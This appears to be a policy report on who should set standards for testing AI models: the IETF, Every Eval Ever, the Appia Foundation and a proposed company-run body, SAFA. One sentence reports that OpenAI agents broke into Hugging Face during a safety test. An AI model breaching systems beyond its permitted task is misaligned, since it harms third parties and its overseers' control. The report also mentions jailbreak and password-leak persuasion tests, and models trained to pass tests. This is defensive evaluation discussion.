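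Paul Fremantle, quoted in InfoQ (2009), thought Gregorio's standard for success was too high, since any protocol that wins even a small share of the internet is a success. Thaler and Aboba recommend waiting five to ten years before declaring a failure, so they would also have called the verdict premature. But the protocol did not recover later, and Google and Microsoft both went on to use JSON for most of their newer interfaces. It did find some use in digital libraries. Another commenter reported that Atom was becoming the fallback format for depositing documents there.

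### What helped adoption

The same group developed the format and the protocol under the same rules, so comparing them helps explain why the format spread more widely. Developers whose programs already handled RSS could add Atom with little extra work, and doing so was useful straight away because there were already Atom feeds to read and programs to read them. The protocol was useful only if both the writing program and the server supported it. One commenter on Gregorio's post had begun adding it to a blog, tried a dozen Mac programs and found none that worked. The commenter wrote, "I won't write server that has no clients". Thaler and Aboba found the same pattern in other protocols, where those that bring benefits when only one side changes do better than those that need both sides to change. Ease of implementation and early benefit are therefore the best-supported explanations for the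 format's spread.

Anyone could read and implement the Atom specification without paying, which mattered too, but probably as a minimum condition for adoption. Thaler and Aboba contrast this openness with WAP, an early system for bringing the web to mobile phones, which carried patent royalties and a $27,000 entrance fee and did not succeed. But RSS was also free, so this cannot explain why anyone would choose Atom over RSS.

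The W3C hosts a public validator that checks feeds and explains any errors. This gives a publisher and the maker of a feed reader a neutral way to find out which of them is at fault. The validator's effect on adoption is hard to establish. Nottingham could parse 98.3% of the feeds he tried, and he considers broken feeds a much smaller problem than in the early days. But a feed can be readable without fully following the specification, and better software may account for much of the improvement. The validator also checks RSS, so it gave Atom no particular advantage.

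Bray wrote a test client for the protocol, called the Ape. It acts as a writing program, tries the operations a server should support, and reports what goes wrong. Developers also brought their programs to meetings and tried them against one another. There is good evidence that these meetings exposed faults, since Google's engineers learned at the April 2007 event how far GData was from the draft.

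None of this testing created demand. The commenter who gave up for lack of clients had already found a helpful service for stress-testing the server. Testing tools can show developers whether their programs work together, but developers still need a reason to write those programs.

### The limits of one case

Atom is a useful example partly because it had some success, but that success also makes it unrepresentative. Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, picked twenty RFCs at random and rated the deployment of only three as high. Six more were medium, and for another four Huitema could not tell. The sample is small. It also leaves out proposals abandoned before publication, so the typical IETF effort probably does worse than these figures suggest. The Atom format was also faster than most, taking about seventeen months from the working group's first draft to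 publication, compared with an average of three years and four months in Huitema's sample.

It is also hard to separate the IETF's contribution from Google's. Google's Blogger was publishing Atom feeds before the standard was finished, which gave developers of feed readers a reason to support the format whatever the IETF decided. Without a similar format that stayed outside the IETF to compare with Atom, nobody can say how much the formal process added.

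Adopting Atom required very little of a company. Google could add RSS to Blogger without dropping Atom, and Microsoft could read Atom without giving up RSS. Neither had to delay a product or publish an embarrassing result, so their support for Atom is weak evidence about how companies would treat a standard that might require either.

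## The case for an open body like the IETF

The IETF published its mission statement, RFC 3935, in October 2004, while the Atom group was still arguing over drafts. It sets out the open participation and rough consensus that Atom relied on, and commits the IETF to making drafts, mailing lists and minutes public. It also calls for "running code", which means experience of building and using what a document describes. In 2012 the IETF, the W3C and three other bodies set out similar principles under the name OpenStand. OpenStand adds that no company or interest group should dominate, that participants should be able to appeal, and that adoption should be voluntary, with the market deciding which standards succeed. It requires specifications to be available to everyone, but lets patent holders charge implementers reasonable fees.

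People who call for open standards in AI evaluation mostly defend the IETF's way of working, rather than the IETF itself as the place to develop those standards.

### Why an open process might suit testing

Batzner and colleagues describe the infrastructure for evaluating AI as a public good. Everybody who produces or reads test results needs it, but "no single entity has sufficient incentive to build it alone". In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Batzner adds that fuller records could especially help small model providers. These providers can't afford to rerun other people's tests, so they must be able to interpret the results.

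An open body also gives outsiders a way to stop a bad rule. A developer would benefit from a standard that let it choose a message limit that made its results look better, or leave out failed runs. Its staff could argue for such a rule in a closed committee without outsiders knowing, but on an IETF mailing list they would have to do so publicly and under their own names. And because rough consensus depends on answering objections, one academic who found a technical flaw could hold up a text that every large company supported.

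The demand for running code may be even more useful for tests than it was for feeds. A reader usually sees something wrong on the screen when two programs interpret a feed differently, but two laboratories that interpret a test differently may each get a plausible number and never notice. Before publishing a test method, a working group could require two laboratories to run the test separately on the same model. If their scores were far apart, the group would need to revise the text.

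The IETF already has an open group that writes test methods for network equipment. *Benchmarking Methodology (bmwg)* lists 47 RFCs that the group has published since 1991 on how to test switches, firewalls and other products. The group also revises its methods, and in 2023 it replaced its 2003 method for testing firewalls. These RFCs are informational documents, not internet standards, and they mostly concern performance. They are still good evidence that an open group can write test methods for products whose makers compete.

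### Every Eval Ever

The nearest attempt for AI is Every Eval Ever, a reporting format and public database that Batzner and colleagues built. It grew out of a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, which says its hosts are the University of Edinburgh, the AI-hosting company Hugging Face and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. The coalition launched the project in February 2026, and the paper followed in June.

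Each record describes one evaluation run of one model. The schema organises the information into five blocks:

- Source metadata identifies the organisation behind the result. It also shows whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer or an independent party.
- Model information gives the model's developer and name, and how the evaluator reached it. The same model can behave differently on a company's hosted service and on the evaluator's own machines.
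- General configuration covers settings such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.
- Evaluation results contain each score, along with its range, its direction and any estimate of uncertainty. A score can also be a level, such as low, medium or high.
- Instance-level data is an optional second file with the individual prompts, answers and scores. For an AI agent, it includes each use of a tool.

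A separate required field names the harness and its version. The designers added a field to the schema only if someone already reported that information, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and others could be expected to report it in future. Atom's designers also tried to standardize what people were already doing.

Converters translate logs from three widely used harnesses into records, so contributors don't have to fill them in by hand. One of the harnesses is Inspect, the UK AISI software used in the capture-the-flag example. Its converter copies the tools, sandbox settings and limits into the record, so a reader should be able to see whether a model was allowed thirty messages or fifty. If the log includes the name of the model that graded the answers, the converter copies that too, so a reader could tell whether a model had graded itself. Volunteers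 have written more converters for public leaderboards.

A validator then checks the record against the schema. Contributors can run it on their own machines, and a bot can run it on anything they submit to the database. The validator warns about likely duplicates but does not reject them.

By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks. Its count of 22,235 models is probably too high, because the list of most-tested models includes "Human" and has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. About 71% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, so the project has mostly gathered results that people had already published elsewhere.

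### One model with two scores

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* recounts how users noticed that LLaMA 65B, a model Meta released in 2023, scored much lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. The benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face then ran three public versions of the test on the model. Stanford's harness, HELM, gave 63.7%, the original code from the test's creators gave 63.6%, and EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, gave 48.8%.

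All three showed the model five solved examples before each question, but they scored its answers differently. HELM had the model write an answer and gave it a point for the right letter. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it. Its prompt also differed slightly, leaving out an opening line about the subject and putting the word "Choices" above the options.

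The choice of harness even changed which model scored higher. On EleutherAI's harness, Falcon 40B scored 52.7% and LLaMA 65B scored 48.8%, but on HELM, Falcon scored 57.1% and LLaMA scored 63.7%.

Filled in from Hugging Face's account, the two records would look roughly like this:

| Field | First record | Second record | Does it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record ID | Unique | Unique | No |
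| Model | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA 65B | No |
| Evaluator | Third party | Third party | No |
| Benchmark | MMLU | MMLU | No |
| Harness name | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness | Yes, it shows where to look |
| Harness version | cab5d89 | e47e01b | Yes, since the method later changed |
| Prompt template | Names the subject | Adds "Choices" | Perhaps partly |
| Additional details | Scores the letter the model writes | Scores the probability of each full answer | Probably the main cause |
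| Score | 0.637 | 0.488 | This is the gap |

A reader can tell from the harness fields that the scores may not be comparable. To find out why, the reader has to examine the code, unless the contributor described the scoring under the optional additional details. Even Hugging Face's account doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the scoring. Scoring is the more likely cause, because the two versions that scored only the letter agreed almost exactly.

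The version matters because volunteers changed EleutherAI's harness during the investigation so that its MMLU scores would match the original code's. A record that gives only the harness's name could refer to the method used before or after that change. Contributors can also enter "unknown" in the required field, according to EvalEval's *Review summary*, a digest of comments on the schema from July 2026.

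This episode is good evidence for openness. Users spotted the problem, Hugging Face could investigate because all the code was public, and volunteers fixed it. A shared reporting format would have made much of the investigation unnecessary, but the scores agreed in the end only because somebody changed the test method.

### Who has the final say

Anyone can submit results to Every Eval Ever or propose a change to its schema. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 commented less formally. Someone who wants a substantial change opens a public issue, and discussion continues until people have settled their disagreements. The maintainers then summarise the discussion and propose to accept, amend, defer or decline the change. If they can't reach consensus among themselves, the majority decides and they record the dissenting views in the change log.

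Batzner and colleagues give an example of a dispute in which developers complain that a leaderboard tested their agent with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new one. Nobody had disputed a result when the paper came out, so this procedure is untested.

| | Atom | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Title, ID, date and usually an author for each entry | Seven compulsory fields for each run, and four more for each result |
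| Extensions | Anyone can add elements, and other software may ignore them | New top-level fields need a new version of the schema; other extras go under "additional details" |
| Validator | Public W3C service that anyone can use to check a feed | Free tool, plus a bot that checks submissions to the database |
| Final say | Chairs judge consensus, the IESG approves, and participants can appeal | Core maintainers |

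Atom's approach to extensions suited a format that thousands of publishers would use without asking permission. Every Eval Ever has a single database to keep consistent, so its stricter rule makes sense, but that rule is further from the Atom founders' aim of a format "freely extensible by anybody".

EvalEval's digest lists 79 open comments on version 0.2.2 of the schema and none resolved. The count overstates the disagreement, since some comments are replies such as "Agreed" and "Good idea". But others raise basic problems. One reviewer asks whether two runs of the same model with different settings should share an ID, which resembles the Atom group's argument over duplicates. Another points out that an average over many tests looks the same in the data as the result of a single test.

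The larger difference from the IETF is that the project's governance rules do not provide for outside review or appeal. This matters little while the database mostly copies public scores, but it would matter much more if a company's reputation depended on a maintainer's decision.

### Whether frontier developers take part

The database includes many runs of frontier developers' models, with 4,443 for GPT-4o alone, but the developers themselves are mostly absent from the project. One of the paper's authors works at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, and none lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer. The paper's breakdown of where the runs came from doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. It lists 108 of about 230,000 runs under Google DeepMind, though volunteers may have copied those from the company's published results.

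A developer could easily take part. EvalEval's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that results submitted through an organisation's own account get a verified mark, and that a converter can copy them to the model's page on Hugging Face. The converter handles only four benchmarks so far, all of which test knowledge or reasoning. It also skips models without a Hugging Face page, which probably excludes most of the frontier developers' closed models. A model's owner can hide results it dislikes from the model's page on Hugging Face, while Every Eval Ever keeps even retracted records.

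Outside the coalition, contributors to Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, have proposed using the schema as the base for their own evaluation results. But frontier developers hold most of the missing information. For example, 98% of the database's rows don't identify the platform the model ran on. In the coalition's sister collection, Evaluation Cards, 78% of results leave out at least one detail of the setup, according to EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. An outsider who copies a score from a paper usually can't fill these gaps, however good the format is.

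### Drafts on AI testing at the IETF

Several people have brought AI testing to the IETF. In August 2026 the benchmarking group's page listed eight related drafts on AI, none of which the group had adopted. All eight were individual submissions, which anyone can post and which expire after six months.

Most of these drafts have little to do with safety. Three concern the networks that connect AI chips. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Agents in Network Operations* (Contreras, 2026) covers agents that run telecoms networks. Another three, by an independent researcher, are mainly about how quickly a service responds to its users. One of these, *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), contains an idea that safety testers could borrow. The draft requires testers to state whether they tested the bare model, the model behind its safety filters, or a larger system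 with tools, and forbids them from comparing results across these levels without adjustment. It also defines rates for policy violations and mistaken refusals, but sets no acceptable level for either.

The draft closest to a safety standard is *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written by four employees of China Mobile. It proposes 55 measures, each defined as the share of test cases an agent passes. Some are specified more exactly than others. The evaluator tests resistance to jailbreaks with an existing collection of prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. For resistance to gradual persuasion, however, the evaluator designs a five-round conversation and checks whether the agent reveals a password. Two laboratories would write different conversations and could get different pass rates from the same agent.

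The draft's sponsors want to turn the measures into an overall security rating. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, Chen's slides for an IETF meeting, reports trial scores of 9.09 out of 100 for one agent, OpenClaw, and 57.06 for another, Hermes. The final score is a weighted sum of four parts, but the weights on the slide (23%, 27%, 25% and 27%) add up to 102%. Public review is good at catching this kind of mistake, and it is easy to fix. Choosing the right weights is much harder, because somebody has to decide how much a leaked password matters compared with a failed shutdown.

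It is also doubtful that this group could take on such work. Its charter, as the IETF quoted it in slides for a 2025 meeting, covers "internetworking technologies" and benchmarks for network devices, systems and services. A test of whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon doesn't clearly fit that scope. *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) is closer to the IETF's usual work. It proposes a common, extensible format for testing agents that manage networks. Like Every Eval Ever, Du complains that existing projects use incompatible formats and produce results that are hard to compare.

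The IETF's interest in AI seems stronger where products have to communicate. In nonbinding votes at an exploratory session on protocols for AI agents in July 2026, participants agreed 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work, and voted 154 to 51 to form a working group. But only 38 thought the proposed scope was correct, while 124 disagreed, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. The votes suggest that many people can support forming a group without agreeing on what it should do.

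### What a charter might say

A working group on AI evaluation reports would need a narrow scope, as Atom's did. The following charter is an illustration and does not come from any existing proposal:

> The group will specify a format for reporting how an AI evaluation was run and its results. It will draw on existing formats and work in public, on a mailing list open to anyone. Every report must identify the model and version, the evaluator and its relationship to the developer, the harness and version, the scoring method, the tools, limits and number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and the result. An evaluator that omits an item must state whether it is unknown or withheld. The group will define how others can add fields without its permission, and it will publish a validator and a set of sample reports. Before the format is final, at least two independently written programs must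 be able to read each other's reports. The group will not choose which tests developers must run, set pass marks, certify or rank models, publish dangerous test material, or operate a database of results.

The LLaMA case is the reason for requiring the scoring method as well as the harness. Distinguishing "unknown" from "withheld" would help with the gaps in Every Eval Ever's data, where a reader often can't tell whether a developer kept a setting private or a volunteer couldn't find it. A company could still keep a setting secret, but it would have to mark it as withheld.

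The exclusions would probably cause the most argument. A group that can't require any test may look too timid to people worried about dangerous models, since a developer could follow the format while reporting only harmless tests. The case for starting with a reporting format is that the group would have plenty of earlier work to build on, which was one of Bray's conditions for a formal process. Designers can compare 31 existing formats to find out which fields people use. They have much less evidence for deciding how well a model may score on a hacking test before its developer must withhold it.

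## The case for a body run by the companies

A frontier developer could follow a reporting format like the one in the charter above and still skip every test for dangerous capabilities. People who want companies to write the standards usually want something more demanding than a reporting format, and they think developers are best placed to build it. Developers have unreleased models, logs and settings that volunteers can't get. They also employ many of the people who know how to run these tests, and they can pay for the computing power.

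Companies have come up with two different plans. The Appia Foundation is a consortium whose members write specifications under a neutral host. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set rules for the most advanced models and help check that developers follow them.

### What the Appia Foundation wants to write

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, launched Appia on 17 June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists thirteen founding members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm. Most of the other nine, such as Siemens and Mastercard, use AI in their own products, but two assess AI systems and one, Armilla AI, insures them.

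The members argue that international standards set broad requirements for AI, while business customers increasingly want evidence that a system meets them. Each customer may ask for different evidence, and each assessor may check it differently. Appia plans to write criteria exact enough for an assessor to use, building on ISO and IEC standards instead of competing with them.

The Appia Foundation divides its specifications into two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" covers what companies have to do, and "Assessment Enablement" covers how an assessor checks that they have done it. As a hypothetical example, an international standard might require developers to manage the risk that people misuse a model. An Appia requirement could then require them to test whether the model helps with hacking, and the matching assessment document could specify how many attempts the test needs and which logs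 the assessor must see.

Together, the two layers could therefore list the required tests and specify how to run them. They might also set pass marks, since Appia promises criteria that a system can meet, but those criteria could concern a company's procedures instead of its model's scores. Meeting them would have legal status only if a law or regulator accepted the result.

### How evidence would pass from supplier to customer

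Appia's most distinctive idea is "evidence pass-through", which lets a customer rely on what its supplier has already shown. Suppose a small firm builds a program on OpenAI's model to draft discharge letters, and a hospital buys it. OpenAI would show an assessor that the model met the relevant specifications. The firm would pass that evidence to the hospital, so nobody would have to repeat OpenAI's tests. The firm would also add its own evidence, perhaps on how the program handles patient records. The hospital would remain responsible for how its staff used the letters.

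This gives companies a commercial reason to take part. The small firm and the hospital both have to be able to use OpenAI's evidence, so a shared structure becomes more useful as more suppliers and customers accept it, even though one company's models seldom have to work with another's. Insurers have their own reason. Armilla's chief executive expects shared criteria to let underwriters price AI risk.

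OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues more broadly that a common technical language would let national institutions trust one another's work. OpenAI also wants a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI standards and testing centre, and does not present Appia as a substitute for government testing.

Pass-through will be hard to get right, however. A model that refuses hacking requests in OpenAI's tests may behave differently once the small firm gives it tools and new instructions, or once OpenAI updates it. For much the same reason, Gaikwad's draft for the IETF forbids unadjusted comparisons between a bare model and a larger system. Appia's specifications will have to define which changes make old evidence useless. The commercial incentive also depends on customers asking for the evidence, and a dangerous model used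 only inside the company that developed it has no customers.

### Membership, fees and patents

Appia has three tiers of membership: steering, general and contributor. General members can help shape all of its work, while contributors take part in particular workstreams. Members write the specifications in working groups open to every member, as Nemko Digital, a founding member, also explains. The steering committee will decide whether Appia develops its own certification schemes. Appia intends to form an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society.

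Appia's FAQ doesn't give its fees, voting rules or patent terms, but they may resemble those of related projects. Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that provides a legal structure for writing specifications. Under the charter of another project there, steering members get seats on the steering committee, which must also approve new members. General members can join every working group. If Appia has similar rules, a company could help write a specification without any say over which specifications the foundation takes on.

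Fees vary a lot between projects. The UXL Foundation, a project on programming specialised chips, lists annual fees on its *Membership* page of $20,000 for steering members, $5,000 for general members and nothing for contributors, on top of Linux Foundation dues. The AAIF, the Linux Foundation's project on AI agents, charges at least $350,000 for each of its eight platinum memberships. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join the AAIF free, but they can't vote. Most companies could easily afford fees like UXL's, but almost no one except large firms could afford the AAIF's top tier.

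Appia's specifications will be publicly available, but they may not be free to use, because one could require a testing technique on which a member owns a patent. According to the Linux Foundation, each Joint Development Foundation project sets its intellectual property terms in its working groups' charters. The Trust over IP Foundation's *Working Group Charter*, a template from a related project, requires each group to choose patent terms, and to choose copyright terms before it starts drafting. Appia's patent terms could therefore differ from one specification to the next. Some of its specifications will also refer to ISO and IEC standards that implementers may have to obtain separately.

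Appia's founding members did not include Anthropic, a leading frontier developer; Meta, a major developer of open models; or Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. At its launch, Appia had a white paper, but members were still drafting the specifications. It is too early to judge whether its criteria are strict or whether assessors can apply them consistently.

### Two meanings of "vendor-neutral"

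The Linux Foundation calls Appia "vendor-neutral", the same term Atom's founders used. In both projects, it means no single supplier owns the result. Rival companies can contribute to an Appia specification without worrying that Google or Microsoft will later take it over, much as Blogger's competitors could support Atom.

The two projects differ more in who can take part. Anyone could join Atom's mailing list, whereas the people writing Appia's text represent members. Appia's neutrality therefore protects its members from one another more than it protects outsiders from them. An academic who spotted a flaw in a draft, for example, might have to join Appia, persuade a member to raise it or go through the advisory board.

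This may matter less than it seems, because Appia's members don't all want the same thing. An AI developer might prefer criteria that are easy to meet, but lax criteria could cause an insurer to lose money or leave an industrial customer with a faulty system. Insurers and industrial customers therefore give Appia a check that a group of only frontier developers would lack. But they can't speak for everyone, such as a person who loses a loan because of a faulty system and is neither a supplier nor a customer of the company that built it.

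### From the Frontier Model Forum to the Hassabis proposal

Frontier developers already had a joint organisation for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has published guidance on testing and safety frameworks, helped fund outside research and arranged for members to share information about threats. But it does not decide whether a member's model is safe enough to release.

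SAFA's planners want it to have more power to carry out its decisions and to take a direct part in testing, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), he called for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

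The body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released it openly. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. A developer would share a frontier model up to thirty days before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, as well as signs of deception.

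The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help design the early ones, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them private, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis wanted participation to be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. He hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

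Other technology executives endorsed the idea, including Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a stronger government role. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

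### How the government dropped out of the plan

Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It became a draft executive order, which then stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 attributes it to public opposition from Meta head Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia head Jensen Huang. Both accounts could be true, since the two executives may have influenced officials. 李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

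The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun talking before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By 24 September the plan was provisionally named SAFA, and The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight.

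SAFA would have four main tasks:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
- It would decide what qualifications independent auditors need.

The second task might be useful after incidents like a recent one, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI-hosting company, during a safety test. A shared rule could set how soon a developer must tell the victim and which details it must pass on to other developers, who may be running similar tests.

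Qualifying auditors could give SAFA more power than the other three tasks. If customers or governments required a SAFA-approved auditor, the companies behind SAFA would have a say in who could inspect them. They could use it to exclude auditors who were incompetent or merely inconvenient to them.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, and some members doubted that it had enough resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but had not settled how the two would divide the work.

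The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. Some of the candidates had not yet heard from the companies.

SAFA had apparently not launched by early December 2026. Its terms may have changed since the September reports, which came out a few days before the companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI.

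### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026), but it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

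FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers fund FINRA, but most firms that trade securities for the public have to belong to it, so a firm that leaves or is expelled can lose its business. FINRA can also fine firms and bar individuals from the industry. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

SAFA would borrow the industry funding and expertise without this legal support.

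| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, for most brokers | Not at first, but later to release a frontier model in the US | No, its standards would be voluntary |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
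| Balance of the board | Public governors outnumber industry's | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not set out |

信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* is one of the reports that SAFA's standards would be voluntary. If testers found that a new model could break into hospital computers and its developer released it anyway, SAFA could perhaps publish the finding or expel the developer, and customers or insurers might then stay away. But the developer could go on selling the model, whereas a broker expelled by its industry's body might have to close.

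Members could make up for some of this by signing a contract to delay any model that failed a test and to pay a penalty if they broke the agreement. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and the ones most likely to ignore a warning might never sign. Agreements between competitors to hold back products also raise antitrust questions.

### The objections from critics of self-regulation

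Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. Former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the idea that AI companies could police themselves. The basic problem is that a developer has to decide whether to accept a finding that could block its own release. Its rivals may not press it hard, since they could be in the same position a month later.

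Supporters can reply that the companies asked for federal oversight first and didn't get it. Voluntary testing might find a dangerous ability that nobody would otherwise have looked for, and a government could later make SAFA's tests compulsory. This is a good argument for starting now, but it doesn't refute Gates, because a body can be useful and still fall short of what is needed.

SAFA could even make a law less likely if politicians took it as a sign that the companies had dealt with the problem. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a similar concern, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation. Giving SAFA a deadline to publish results or hand its tests over to a public agency could reduce this danger. Hassabis proposed that binding rules follow quickly once the tests worked, but the September plan had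 no government partner to impose them.

Zuckerberg and Huang object from the opposite side, questioning the need for new AI rules. Huang has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose from a slowdown, but that doesn't make him wrong. Much of the case for testing holds even if he is right, because people who don't believe AI threatens humanity can still want to know whether a model can break into other companies' computers.

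If 李's account is right, the two executives' opposition helped stop a body with government oversight, and their rivals then planned one without it. Meta could stay out of SAFA at first, but customers might later expect it to meet standards that its competitors had written.

### Whether open-model developers would be shut out

Developers of open models publish their models so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to these developers and give them no say in the standards, according to 李. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that Gomez agreed AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

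Hassabis's proposal had some protection against this. It would exempt small developers unless their models reached the frontier, and it would put open-source representatives on the board. SAFA's planners also did not expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many other open-model developers. But a developer that was exempt at first and crossed the threshold two years later would have to deal with rules it had no part in writing, and SAFA would also decide where the threshold was.

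A rule could heavily affect open models without mentioning them. If the hacking test had a pass mark of 20% and measured models with their safeguards on, a closed and an open model with the same abilities could both pass. But users can often remove an open model's safeguards, so a careful tester might test it with them off, and it could then fail. The stricter rule might be justified, since criminals can remove safeguards too, but it would also help companies that sell closed models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had persuaded a committee that met in private and had no open-model developers on it.

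### Design questions for a self-regulator

The fullest attempt to fix the FINRA model is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. It responded to the July proposal, before the companies gave up on federal oversight. It identifies five unresolved questions: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

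Nguyen and colleagues compare the independence of company-funded testing to that of credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged public trust when the ratings turned out to be wrong. FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts of interest by giving public governors a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues think this may not be enough, because public governors can develop their own conflicts over time.

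They would split the work three ways instead. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, including the definition of "safe". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies could then contribute money and engineers without paying for the rules that bind them. SAFA as reported would do nearly the reverse. The leading developers would set up the body that writes the standards, and that body might also run the tests.

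Under this split, a separately funded group would have to learn things about the models that their developers already know, and philanthropists or governments would have to fund it. But the split deals with the conflict more directly than a few independent board seats would.

Access is just as important. Companies currently decide, one release at a time, whether outsiders can test their models, and testers work under non-disclosure agreements. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about getting access to the next model. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement that would commit a company to several years of both funding and access, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. The agreement would cover models that the company uses internally but hasn't released, which Appia's customers would have little reason to ask about.

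A testing body would face national security risks that FINRA never did. A test might reveal how to carry out a serious attack, and the body's early access to every frontier model would make it an obvious target for spies. The article recommends deciding who may see what before a test produces such a finding. The public would get a rating, the developer confidential details, and officials with clearance the most dangerous information. Intelligence agencies could advise on threats but would not write the tests.

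The article also proposes reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because people in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to trust a body that American companies fund. It proposes that the body describe its early results as provisional, since a model can change soon after testers certify it. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to certify a developer's testing process and keep monitoring its models.

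They think industry could pay for and staff most of this but could not provide a neutral convener. They want a small coalition, including a defence research institution, a civil-society group and measurement scientists, to draft the design with the companies and the government.

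## The case for formal standards bodies and governments

People who want governments and formal standards bodies to set the tests see SAFA's lack of legal backing as its main weakness. A developer can leave a voluntary body when a test threatens its next release, but it can't opt out of the law in a country where it sells its models.

Legal powers would also let testers work without a developer's permission. A regulator could demand the logs, the harness and a version of the model without its safeguards, and ask about models that a company uses only internally. Governments also know things about criminal and foreign hackers that they wouldn't tell a committee of companies, and this knowledge can affect which abilities are worth testing.

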